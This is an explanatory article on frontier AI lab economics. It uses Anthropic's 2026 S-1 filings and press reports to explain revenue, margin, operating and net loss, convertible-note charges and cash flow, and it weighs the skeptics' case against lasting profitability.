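# Can frontier AI labs turn a profit? The evidence of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

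## How an AI lab makes money and how its profit is measured

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is one of a few "frontier labs", which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported on a leaked draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report, states that Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, while its revenue grew twelvefold. If losses rise along with sales, can a lab ever earn more than it spends on computing?

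A company can report several different profits and losses for the same period, because each measure counts a different set of costs. The same draft put Anthropic's net loss for 2025 at $42 billion, about five times the operating loss. When the public version came out in October, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Two days later the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed to a cash flow of $3.9 billion and called the company profitable.

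### What a lab sells

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. A software developer connects a product to the model through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) and pays by the token. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) defines a token as a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, lists a price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, a model for complex coding and professional work. At those rates, sending in a 50,000-token contract and getting back a 2,000-token summary costs 24 cents. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) may make a hundred such calls while it reads files, edits them and runs tests. A lab's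 sales can therefore grow quickly even when it gains few new customers.

Subscribers instead pay a fixed monthly fee. Sacra gives the price of Claude Pro as $20 a month and of Claude Max, which has higher usage limits, as $100 or $200. A subscriber who rarely opens the app costs the lab almost nothing, while one who uses the full allowance every day may cost more to serve than the fee brings in. Many business contracts combine a fee for each employee with a charge for usage. In the first nine months of 2026, usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions the other 21%.

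Many of these sales go through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to businesses and also offer them Claude through their cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly put the share at more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

When a lab sells through a cloud marketplace, its reported revenue depends on which company counts as the seller under accounting rules. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20. If the lab counts as the seller, it records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. If the cloud company does, the lab records only its net revenue of $80. The lab's profit is the same either way, but its revenue is 25% higher under the first method. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), which predates the public filing, advised investors to use the net figure.

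### What a lab pays for

A lab's largest cost is compute, which is the computing capacity (mostly AI chips in data centers) that it rents, leases or buys. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Dina. A lab uses this capacity for two different jobs.

Training is the computing work of building a model. It includes the long final run that produces the finished system and the earlier research runs, many of which yield nothing useful. The lab pays for all this before the model earns anything, and the cost does not depend on how many people later buy or use the model.

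Serving, which engineers call inference, is running the finished model to answer customers. Every request uses chip time, so the cost rises with use. A lab can postpone training, at some risk to its future products, but it must pay for serving whenever it answers a customer.

The two jobs also overlap in time, because the lab trains its next model while customers pay for the current one. A single year's accounts therefore combine the income from an older model with the cost of a newer one. Outsiders often see only the total. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives compute and infrastructure as one expense, and *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure covers both training new models and serving customers. For this reason, Sacra warns that dividing Anthropic's revenue by its compute expense does not give a gross margin.

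Besides compute, labs spend money on staff, sales and administration. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. Labs pay employees partly in shares, which uses no cash but gives them part ownership of the company. Several of the disagreements over profit are about how to count this share-based pay.

### The measures of profit, with an invented example

Imagine a small lab named Tern. Its results for one year look like this:

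| Measure | How Tern arrives at it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75 million of usage plus $25 million of subscriptions | $100 million |
| Run-rate revenue | Last 28 days of usage ($9 million) × 13, plus last month of subscriptions ($3 million) × 12 | $153 million |
| Gross margin | Revenue minus $40 million for serving, as a share of revenue | 60% |
| Adjusted operating profit | The remaining $60 million, minus $35 million for training, $12 million for cash salaries and $8 million for sales and offices | $5 million profit |
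| Operating profit or loss | The adjusted figure, minus $8 million of pay in shares and $2 million of shares given to charity | $5 million loss |
| Net profit or loss | The operating loss, plus $2 million of interest earned, minus an $80 million rise in the value of a convertible note | $83 million loss |
| Operating cash flow | $108 million received, minus $95 million paid out | $13 million inflow |

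**Revenue** is what the lab earned by delivering its service during the year. In December some customers also paid Tern $6 million for use in the following year. Tern cannot count that money as revenue until it delivers the service.

**Run-rate revenue** is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year. Tern uses the formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, citing an unnamed source, attributed to Anthropic (quoted in Willison 2026). As a forecast, run-rate revenue assumes that revenue will stay at its latest level, so it will be too low for a lab that keeps growing and too high for one that loses customers. For a fast-growing company, it is also much higher than the revenue in the accounts. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) dates the $65 billion rate to the end of July, when Anthropic's latest full quarter had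 brought in about $11.5 billion, equivalent to about $46 billion a year.

**Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Tern keeps 60 cents of each dollar, so each extra sale helps it, provided that new customers cost about as much to serve as existing ones. Gross margin excludes training costs, so a lab can have an excellent gross margin and still lose money every year because of its spending on new models.

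**Operating profit or loss** is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, before financing charges and tax. Those costs include training, salaries, sales expenses and pay in shares. Tern has an operating loss of $5 million.

**Adjusted operating profit** is the same calculation with some costs left out, and each company chooses which. Anthropic excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, Nolan reports. The argument for excluding them is that neither uses cash the lab needs for chips and wages. But employees accept shares in place of salary, so a lab that stopped issuing them would probably have to pay more in cash. Meanwhile, existing owners bear the cost, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. Tern leaves out $10 million of such items, which turns its $5 million loss into a $5 million profit.

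**Net profit or loss** is what remains after every charge, and on this measure Tern's result falls sharply. Tern had earlier borrowed $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The note entitles the lender to one million shares, each worth $50 at the start of the year and $130 by December. The value of what Tern owes therefore rises from $50 million to $130 million, and accounting rules require it to record the $80 million increase as a loss, though no cash leaves the company. The charge arises only because investors now value Tern more highly, and it stops once the note turns into shares.

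The same mechanism accounts for about $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes it as "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge" and gives the example of Amazon, which recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic stock.

**Operating cash flow** is the cash a business takes in from its operations minus the cash it pays out for them. Tern received $100 million for the year's service, $6 million in advance payments and $2 million in interest. It spent $95 million on serving, training, cash salaries, sales and offices, so its operating cash flow was $13 million. Pay in shares, the charitable gift and the note don't count because they moved no cash. Operating cash flow also excludes money spent on buying equipment. If Tern had paid $30 million for chips on the last day of the year,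 its operating cash flow would still be $13 million, but its bank balance would have fallen by $17 million over the year.

Tern's founders could truthfully tell investors that the lab is profitable and generates cash, while a critic could truthfully report a loss of $83 million on sales of $100 million. The operating result is the best single guide to whether a lab covers its costs, because it includes training and pay in shares and ignores swings in the value of the lab's own financing. But it doesn't settle the main disagreement between optimists and skeptics, which is whether training is an investment that a lab could scale back or a cost it must pay forever to stay in business. Without the cost of training, Tern would have made an operating profit of $30 million, and it could have kept earning at that rate until customers left for a rival's newer model.

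### The prospectus and its leaks

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. It contains the prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts, its risks and the rights that shareholders will have. Outside auditors check the annual accounts, but the figures for the months since the last full year are usually unaudited, as Anthropic's were for 2026. SEC staff review the document and can ask for more information, but they do not vouch for its accuracy, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes. The cover also warns that the information is incomplete and may change. Even so, an S-1 is much stronger evidence than a press leak or a pitch to investors, because US law makes a company liable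 for material misstatements in it.

A company may first submit a draft of its S-1 confidentially, which lets it answer the regulator's questions in private and drop the plan without much embarrassment. If it goes ahead, it files the S-1 publicly, but it may not sell shares until the filing takes legal effect, as Anthropic notes on the cover of its S-1.

"Confidential" means only that the SEC does not publish the draft. Bankers, lawyers and auditors still have to work on it, often for months, and any of them can pass on a copy. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the October filing named 22 underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. Figures also leak through the company's talks with prospective investors. In one such case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, Bloomberg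 saw documents with preliminary second-quarter results.

In Anthropic's case, the process took less than six months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Reuters published its report on 28 September, after its reporter Echo Wang reviewed the draft (the "September draft" below). Anthropic declined to comment, and other outlets had to rely on the Reuters account.

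Further figures leaked around 20 October, though such early numbers can be inaccurate. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, but Sacra gave 15% after Anthropic had filed its full third-quarter results.

Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October. This "October filing" contained accounts up to 30 June and left several spaces blank, including the share price and the company's total compute commitments (the amount it has agreed to spend on future computing capacity). Anthropic filed the first amendment, the "November amendment", on 2 November. Companies usually amend an S-1 to answer comments from SEC staff or to update their accounts, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes this one as an update to the accounts. It added results for July to September and the total for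 compute commitments, but still left the company's run-rate revenue for the end of October blank. Anthropic gave a price range on 17 November in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

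## What Anthropic's accounts show from 2024 to autumn 2026

With the November amendment, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's published results covered 2024 to the end of September 2026. Over that time the company went from spending several dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue to making an operating profit in one quarter, then returned to a small operating loss. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

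| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Compute per $1 of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin | Net loss | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | about 2.4 | about $6.30 | −2.98 | — | about 8.3 | — |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | $1.60 | −8.06 | −159% (first half) | about 42 | −2.0 (first nine months) |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | $0.55 | −0.69 | 10% | 80.7 | +3.9 |
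| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.4 | $0.72 | −1.67 | −13% | in first half | in first half |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | about 5.5 | $0.48 | +0.97 | 19% | in first half | in first half |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 8.9 to 10.7 (estimate) | $0.52 to $0.63 | −0.57 | 15% | 23.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the annual figures come from Reuters, as relayed by Dina and by Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*. The 2024 net loss comes from *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

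Several entries in the table are calculated from other figures. Compute cost three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, so the 2024 bill was about $2.4 billion. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year totals minus those for the second quarter. The second quarter's compute cost is based on Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who calculated from the October filing that Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue.

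### Does compute cost more than it brings in?

Anthropic's compute costs were more than six times its revenue in 2024 and 1.6 times its revenue in 2025, but only a little over half its revenue in the first six months of 2026. Parekh's quarterly series starts at $2.51 of compute per dollar of revenue in early 2025, so the ratio fell by about four-fifths in five quarters.

Anthropic's revenue grew at a faster rate than its compute costs throughout this period. Between 2024 and 2025 revenue grew twelvefold while compute costs tripled. But compute costs had started at six times revenue, so the gap in dollars still widened. Revenue rose by $4.2 billion in 2025 and compute costs by $4.9 billion, which is $1.16 of extra compute for each extra dollar of sales. Anyone who had only the annual figures in the September draft could reasonably expect the gap to keep widening.

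The October filing showed that the gap had closed. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $15.1 billion higher than a year earlier and compute costs were $6.6 billion higher, so compute costs rose 44 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The change came around the turn of the year. Revenue jumped from $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Compute cost about $3.4 billion that quarter. The claim was therefore right about Anthropic's accounts in dollar terms for 2025, but wrong for 2026.

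The ratio is limited as evidence because its compute figure combines serving with training. It can fall because customers have become cheaper to serve or because sales grew faster than research. It also counts only the compute that Anthropic used in the period, not what it has committed to buy later.

The ratio of compute spending to revenue probably rose again in the third quarter. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic's total costs rose from 81 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 85 cents in the third. Compute accounted for 48 of the 81 cents, and other costs for 33. If those other costs grew in step with revenue, compute cost about 52 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter; if they did not grow at all, it cost about 63 cents. Either way, Anthropic spent far less on compute than it took in as revenue, but the rapid improvement of the previous year had stopped.

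### Why the loss grew so much in late 2025

Anthropic lost $2.14 billion from operations in the first half of 2025 and almost three times as much in the second half. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (EconoTimes and Franzen, 2026) gives the first-half results, and the second-half figures are the annual totals minus those results. The table is again in billions of dollars.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
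|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 3.42 |
| Compute cost | 2.33 | 5.00 |
| All other operating costs | 0.97 | 4.35 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 5.92 |

Compute was Anthropic's largest cost in 2025, at 58% of operating expenses, but it explains little of the $3.8 billion increase in the loss between the first and second halves of the year. Compute costs exceeded revenue by $1.2 billion in the first half and $1.6 billion in the second, a difference of only $0.4 billion. The other $3.4 billion of the increase came from costs such as pay, sales, marketing and administration.

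Part of that increase may have been a single item, the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had used in training. But costs other than compute rose further, from an average of about $2.2 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025 to about $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's operating loss shrank in 2026 because revenue grew faster than all its costs, not because it cut any of them.

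### The one profitable quarter

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.04 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.84 a year earlier. According to Franzen's breakdown, compute cost $8.95 billion, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Staff cost $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion, or about 19 cents each per dollar of revenue. Remaining costs came to about 11 cents.

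The $693 million operating loss for that half combines a loss of about $1.67 billion from January to March with a profit of $974 million from April to June. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes the second-quarter result as the company's first operating profit, and Rijo, quoting the November amendment, gives the same figure for that quarter. That profit was about 8 cents per dollar of revenue, after deducting the costs of training and stock-based pay.

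Anthropic's adjusted profit for the half, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, was $1.62 billion. The excluded costs came to about $2.3 billion, or 14 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter alone, they were $3.0 billion.

The adjusted measure still includes training costs, so a positive margin means that revenue covered that period's research as well as the cost of serving customers.

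### Why Anthropic slipped back in the third quarter

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. In the passage Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation matching program, which adds to employees' gifts to charity.

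Short-term compute is capacity that a lab rents at short notice. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it expected. The company could either rent more capacity at a high price or turn customers away and slow its research.

The $5.0 billion is the full price of that capacity. Anthropic would have paid much of it under long-term contracts too, so it could have avoided only the premium for short-term compute. Anthropic says that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than long-term compute, but doesn't give the difference in that passage. A premium of 13% would be enough to account for the operating loss, because the same capacity would then have cost $4.4 billion at long-term prices. If the premium was 50%, Anthropic would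 have saved $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

The donation match was also larger than the loss. Without it, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with stock-based pay counted as a cost. Whether to exclude the match depends on how often such charges recur. Charitable gifts do not help the company serve customers or build models, so they are little evidence of whether an AI lab can cover its costs. But they are still an expense for shareholders, and the company chose to take it on.

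The adjusted margin excludes the match, so the match cannot explain its fall from 19% to 15%. The leaked figure of 11% had suggested a larger fall. Adjusted profit still rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher, but revenue rose by $5.4 billion. About 5 cents of each added dollar of revenue became adjusted profit, compared with about 41 cents in the quarter before.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the expensive short-term compute as the main reason. Nolan's second reason is that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

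Lower prices could account for more than half of the fall in Anthropic's adjusted margin. A price cut reduces profit by its full amount unless it brings in extra business or the newer models cost less to run. If Anthropic had sold the same amount of usage at the old prices, its adjusted margin would have been about 17%. This probably overstates the effect, since some customers would have used Claude less at the old prices.

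One of the two causes may be temporary. Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online, which would restore some of the margin. The other cause, price cuts made under pressure from competitors, is harder to reverse. In a warning from the October filing that Nolan quotes, the company expects that "our losses will continue" as it invests. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers forecast.

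### Why the net losses were so much larger

Anthropic's net losses of $42 billion in 2025 and $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 came mainly from its convertible notes. As in Tern's case, the company records the notes at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for them, and counts any increase in that value as a loss.

Anthropic's valuation rose quickly, reaching $965 billion when it raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Each increase added to the net loss. The next table shows how the operating loss became the net loss in each period, in billions of dollars.

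| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Rise in the value of notes and similar financing | about 34 | 72.39 | 21.94 |
| All other items, net | about 0 | 7.67 | 0.79 |
| Net loss | about 42 | 80.75 | 23.29 |

The charge on notes and similar financing made up about four-fifths of the net loss in 2025 and nine-tenths in the first half of 2026. Noteholders gained at the expense of existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company when the notes convert. The charge is unrelated to the price of chips or electricity.

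The $7.67 billion of other items in the first half of 2026 came mainly from a revaluation rather than an ordinary cost. Anthropic recorded a charge of about $8.8 billion on agreements under which Google and Amazon were to buy notes from it. A promise to sell notes on terms fixed earlier generally becomes more costly to the seller as its shares rise, and Parekh confirms that this charge, like the note charge, came from fair-value accounting. Citing the technology publication The Information, Parekh notes that without the note charge, Anthropic would have lost $8.4 billion in those six months and $7.7 billion in all of 2025. These figures don't show that the underlying business got worse, because the first includes the $8.8 billion charge, while nearly all of the second was a real operating loss. Without either charge, Anthropic would have made a net profit of about $0.4 billion in the first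 half of 2026, probably thanks to interest on its cash.

Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.936 billion, or 94%, of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). On 2 November, The Deep View, an AI newsletter, blamed the loss on computing costs, while other outlets blamed the notes. Computing could not have been the main cause, because revenue covered all but $567 million of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating expenses. The Deep View's explanation fits that $567 million operating loss, which short-term compute helped to cause.

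Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was the accounting adjustment on financing. The operating loss for the same period was about $1.3 billion.

These charges should shrink once the notes have become shares, and much of that conversion may already have happened by September. Shareholders' equity, the value of a company's assets minus its debts and other prior claims, rose from minus $127.6 billion at the end of June to $7.6 billion three months later, according to Sirois (2026), in *Everyone Sees Anthropic's $104B Loss*. Notes turning into shares could explain this $135 billion rise, as could a reclassification of other financing as equity. New money cannot explain it, because Anthropic's cash hardly changed over the quarter. Mowshowitz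 considered the notes effectively converted by late October.

Sirois also reports that seven analysts expect earnings of $1.16 a share for the last quarter of 2026. That forecast makes sense only if the note charges have mostly ended or the analysts ignore them.

### Cash in hand

Cash flow is harder to distort with revaluations, and Anthropic's improved sharply. Its operations used $1.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025 and generated $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, the first such period with positive operating cash flow.

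Some of that inflow may have been temporary. Franzen reports that Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. If a customer pays in June for July's usage, or a lab pays its June cloud bill in July, first-half cash flow is higher and second-half cash flow is lower. The cash inflow exceeded adjusted profit for the same six months by $2.3 billion, and timing probably accounts for part of the difference.

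Anthropic had an operating cash inflow of $2.64 billion in the third quarter, compared with an outflow of $511 million a year earlier, according to Sirois, who owns Anthropic shares and argues for buying more. The inflow was close to the quarter's adjusted profit of $2.46 billion. Anthropic's operations generated cash despite an operating loss mainly because stock-based pay and the donation match are expenses that used no cash.

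Yet Anthropic's cash and short-term investments barely grew, from $131.7 billion at the end of June to $131.8 billion at the end of September. The company must have used roughly $2.5 billion of the quarter's operating cash inflow for something else, most likely buying equipment and other long-term assets, which operating cash flow excludes. After such spending, it was close to breaking even in cash.

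Almost all of Anthropic's reserves came from investors. The company started 2026 with $20.3 billion, and financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, about 28 times as much as its operations did. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, according to Nolan.

Still, Anthropic has used up little of what investors gave it. It had raised $141.1 billion by the time of the October filing, only about $9 billion more than it held at the end of June. Its accumulated deficit, the total of its past net losses minus any profits, was $156.2 billion on 30 September. The deficit exceeds the total raised, yet Anthropic still had most of that money, so most of the deficit cannot have come from spending cash.

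## The case that profit is still a leap of faith

Skeptics doubt that figures like these can show whether Anthropic will make money in the long run. By November 2026 the company had reported a single quarter of operating profit, and it had slipped back into a loss in the next one. To expect lasting profit from such a short record is, on this view, a leap of faith. Different critics made different parts of the case during 2026, but the parts fit together as one argument:

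1. A lab's costs rise as fast as its revenue, or faster.
2. Each model soon loses its value, so the lab must keep paying for a new one.
3. The lab has to order compute before it knows how much its customers will want.
4. Customers can leave, and competitors can force prices down.
5. A profit today is therefore poor evidence of profit in later years, which investors have to take on trust.

The conclusion is true of every company in a weak sense, because nobody can be sure of future sales from past accounts. But a water company's past results are a good guide to its future, since its pipes last for decades and its customers have no other supplier. The skeptics need the first four claims to show that an AI lab's past results are a much worse guide than usual.

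### Do costs still rise as fast as revenue?

This claim looked strongest in the days after Reuters reported on the September draft, when the latest annual figures were for 2025. On 30 September, the technology blogger Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that anyone who believed Anthropic was already profitable was "as crazy as they are." Gruber argued that the company would plant stories in the press saying it was profitable, using accounting methods it refused to define, but would never make the claim in writing.

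Less than four weeks later, Anthropic did put it in writing. Its October filing reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, after training costs and stock-based pay. Gruber was closer to right about the word "now," because the post appeared on the last day of the third quarter, in which Anthropic turned out to have made an operating loss. That quarter was profitable on the company's own adjusted measure, so it was reasonable to ask which costs a claim of profit left out.

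The 2026 accounts also show that compute costs rose by much less than revenue in the first half of the year, so skeptics who relied on the 2025 figures have to give up the broader claim about costs.

The claim became somewhat more plausible again in the third quarter, when Anthropic's operating expenses rose by about $1.28 for each dollar of revenue it added over the previous quarter. Anthropic added $5.4 billion in sales in three months and still ended up with a worse operating result, though a single quarter with an unusual amount of expensive short-term compute doesn't establish a trend.

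### Why each model needs a successor

A frontier model earns most of its money before a competitor, or the lab itself, releases a better one, often within a year. Once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches last year's Claude, customers whose work that Claude handled well have little reason to keep paying Anthropic's prices. Anthropic can then charge a premium only for tasks that need its newest model.

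Tern, the invented lab with revenue of $100 million, spent $35 million on training. Suppose each of its next two models costs twice as much to train as the one before, while Tern still keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs and its other expenses don't change. To hold its operating loss at $5 million, it would need revenue of $158 million in the first year and $275 million in the second. That is growth of 58% and then 74%, and the required rate would keep rising toward 100% a year for as long as training costs kept doubling.

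If Tern's revenue stalled at $158 million in the second year, its loss would jump to $75 million. Its accounts would not have shown the risk, because they look healthy as long as sales grow fast enough to pay for the next model. But the danger depends on training costs continuing to double. If they leveled off at $70 million, Tern would break even at about $167 million in revenue and make a profit on any sales beyond that.

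Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence that a lab's business suffers quickly when its models fall behind. Quarterly revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period of poor model quality, when users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions two other possible causes, customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model and a seasonal dip in use. Growth of 47% in three months is also still fast, so any harm was mild. The accounts don't yet cover a long period in which Anthropic was clearly behind.

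### Ordering compute before the demand exists

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew about twelvefold, so a forecast made that far ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Anthropic's own forecasts have missed by a wide margin. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a collection of press coverage compiled by a marketplace for shares in private companies, reports that in the summer of 2025 Anthropic told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. The company made its first quarterly operating profit less than a year later. It had projected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion for that quarter, but it earned $974 million on $11.56 billion.

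These errors were all in Anthropic's favor, but they still support the skeptics, because if the people with the best information could not predict demand a year ahead, outside investors can't either. An error in either direction costs money. When demand beat expectations in the third quarter, Anthropic had to pay extra for short-term compute. If demand had fallen short, it could have been left paying for unused chips.

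The 2026 accounts don't weaken this part of the argument, because a company records the cost of compute as it uses it. The commitments grew from $518 billion in the September draft, according to Reuters, to $895.4 billion in the November amendment, according to EconoTimes. The latter figure is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover about 15% of it.

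Green's (2026) main objection, in *Anthropic's $2tn IPO asks the public to carry the risk*, is that the listing moves the risk of these commitments onto new shareholders, who get neither control nor dividends. Green published on the day of the October filing but used the earlier figure of $518 billion, so the later total strengthens the objection. However, the objection concerns whether the shares are a fair deal, and a lab could be very profitable while offering its investors poor terms.

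### Who could take the profit

RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026), an opinion article from May, argued that much of Anthropic's growth came from volatile business budgets, such as those for research and development. Large customers can delay, renegotiate or abandon contracts, and because Anthropic relied on relatively few customers, each such decision could hurt the company.

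Anthropic's largest cost is compute, which a handful of companies control. Some of them also invest in Anthropic and have the money to build competing models. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models. RealClearMarkets also argued that competition in an industry like this tends to remove unusually high profits. A supplier can raise the price of chips or undercut the lab's products.

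By the summer, Anthropic was spending a shrinking share of its revenue on compute, so suppliers had not taken the profit in this way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with one another for Anthropic's business, and a supplier that owns Anthropic shares would lose part of its investment if it ruined the company. The third quarter fits the argument better, because Anthropic ran short of compute and had to accept a high price for short-term supply.

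The article's complaint that Anthropic relied on a small group of funders is also out of date. The company's operations have brought in cash since the start of 2026. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that its IPO raised $68 billion from the public markets, along with $26 billion from a private offering.

Competition between labs is the more serious threat. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. It warned that the lead could be fleeting, since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter are consistent with that warning.

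Several critics who wrote after the October filing no longer disputed that the existing business made money. The technology newsletter Stratechery called the core business very profitable but said competition might eliminate all of its profits. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, a conversation with the investor Evangelos Simoudis, Lorica (2026) weighed Anthropic's improving economics against open-weight competition and the company's dependence on coding. This argument is better than the September one because it doesn't depend on the accounts being misleading. It is also harder to test, because Anthropic could report any profit now and still lose its profits to competitors later.

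Unlike some critics, the technology writer Ed Zitron did not change course. In September Gruber had linked to an attack on Anthropic's "profitability swindle" in Zitron's newsletter. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026), published the day after the November amendment, still described generative AI's effect on the world economy as "dubious." If that is right, businesses that gain little from AI will eventually spend less on it, however good the lab's margins look now.

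Azhar (2026), in *What Anthropic is really listing*, replies that critics mistake Anthropic for a seller of tokens that keep losing value. Azhar argues that the company sells machine intelligence that can produce software, scientific discoveries and other intangible assets, which make up 92% of the value of S&P 500 companies. This answers the charge that the product isn't worth much, but not Stratechery's objection, because competition can leave buyers with nearly all the value a product creates, even when that value is enormous.

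Ingram, who compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, makes a similar distinction using the dot-com crash. The internet became as important as its promoters had hoped, and some of the ideas that failed in the 1990s later worked for other companies. Webvan, an online grocer, went bankrupt, while Amazon built a huge business out of home delivery. Ingram concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may not be among the survivors.

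### What Anthropic warns investors about

Anthropic's own warnings support parts of the skeptical case. In its October filing, the company states that its losses will continue. Augment reports that earlier in the year it also cautioned investors that the quarters after its first profitable one might not be profitable, as compute commitments came due. The next quarter was unprofitable, though more because of expensive short-term rentals and the donation match than because of long-term contracts.

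*Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes a more striking phrase, about investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance." The words "at first glance" imply that Anthropic considers the spending justified but recognizes that its present size does not make the justification obvious.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it does not achieve this. That condition matters more than any general warning about losses, because it would make long-run profit depend on a research race, and margins and growth rates don't show who will win it.

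Anthropic may also choose to give up some profit. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other aims. On the cover of the October filing, Anthropic lists two of these aims: the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could delay a model on safety grounds even if shareholders would earn more from releasing it sooner.

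Shareholders who disagreed could do little about it. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board.

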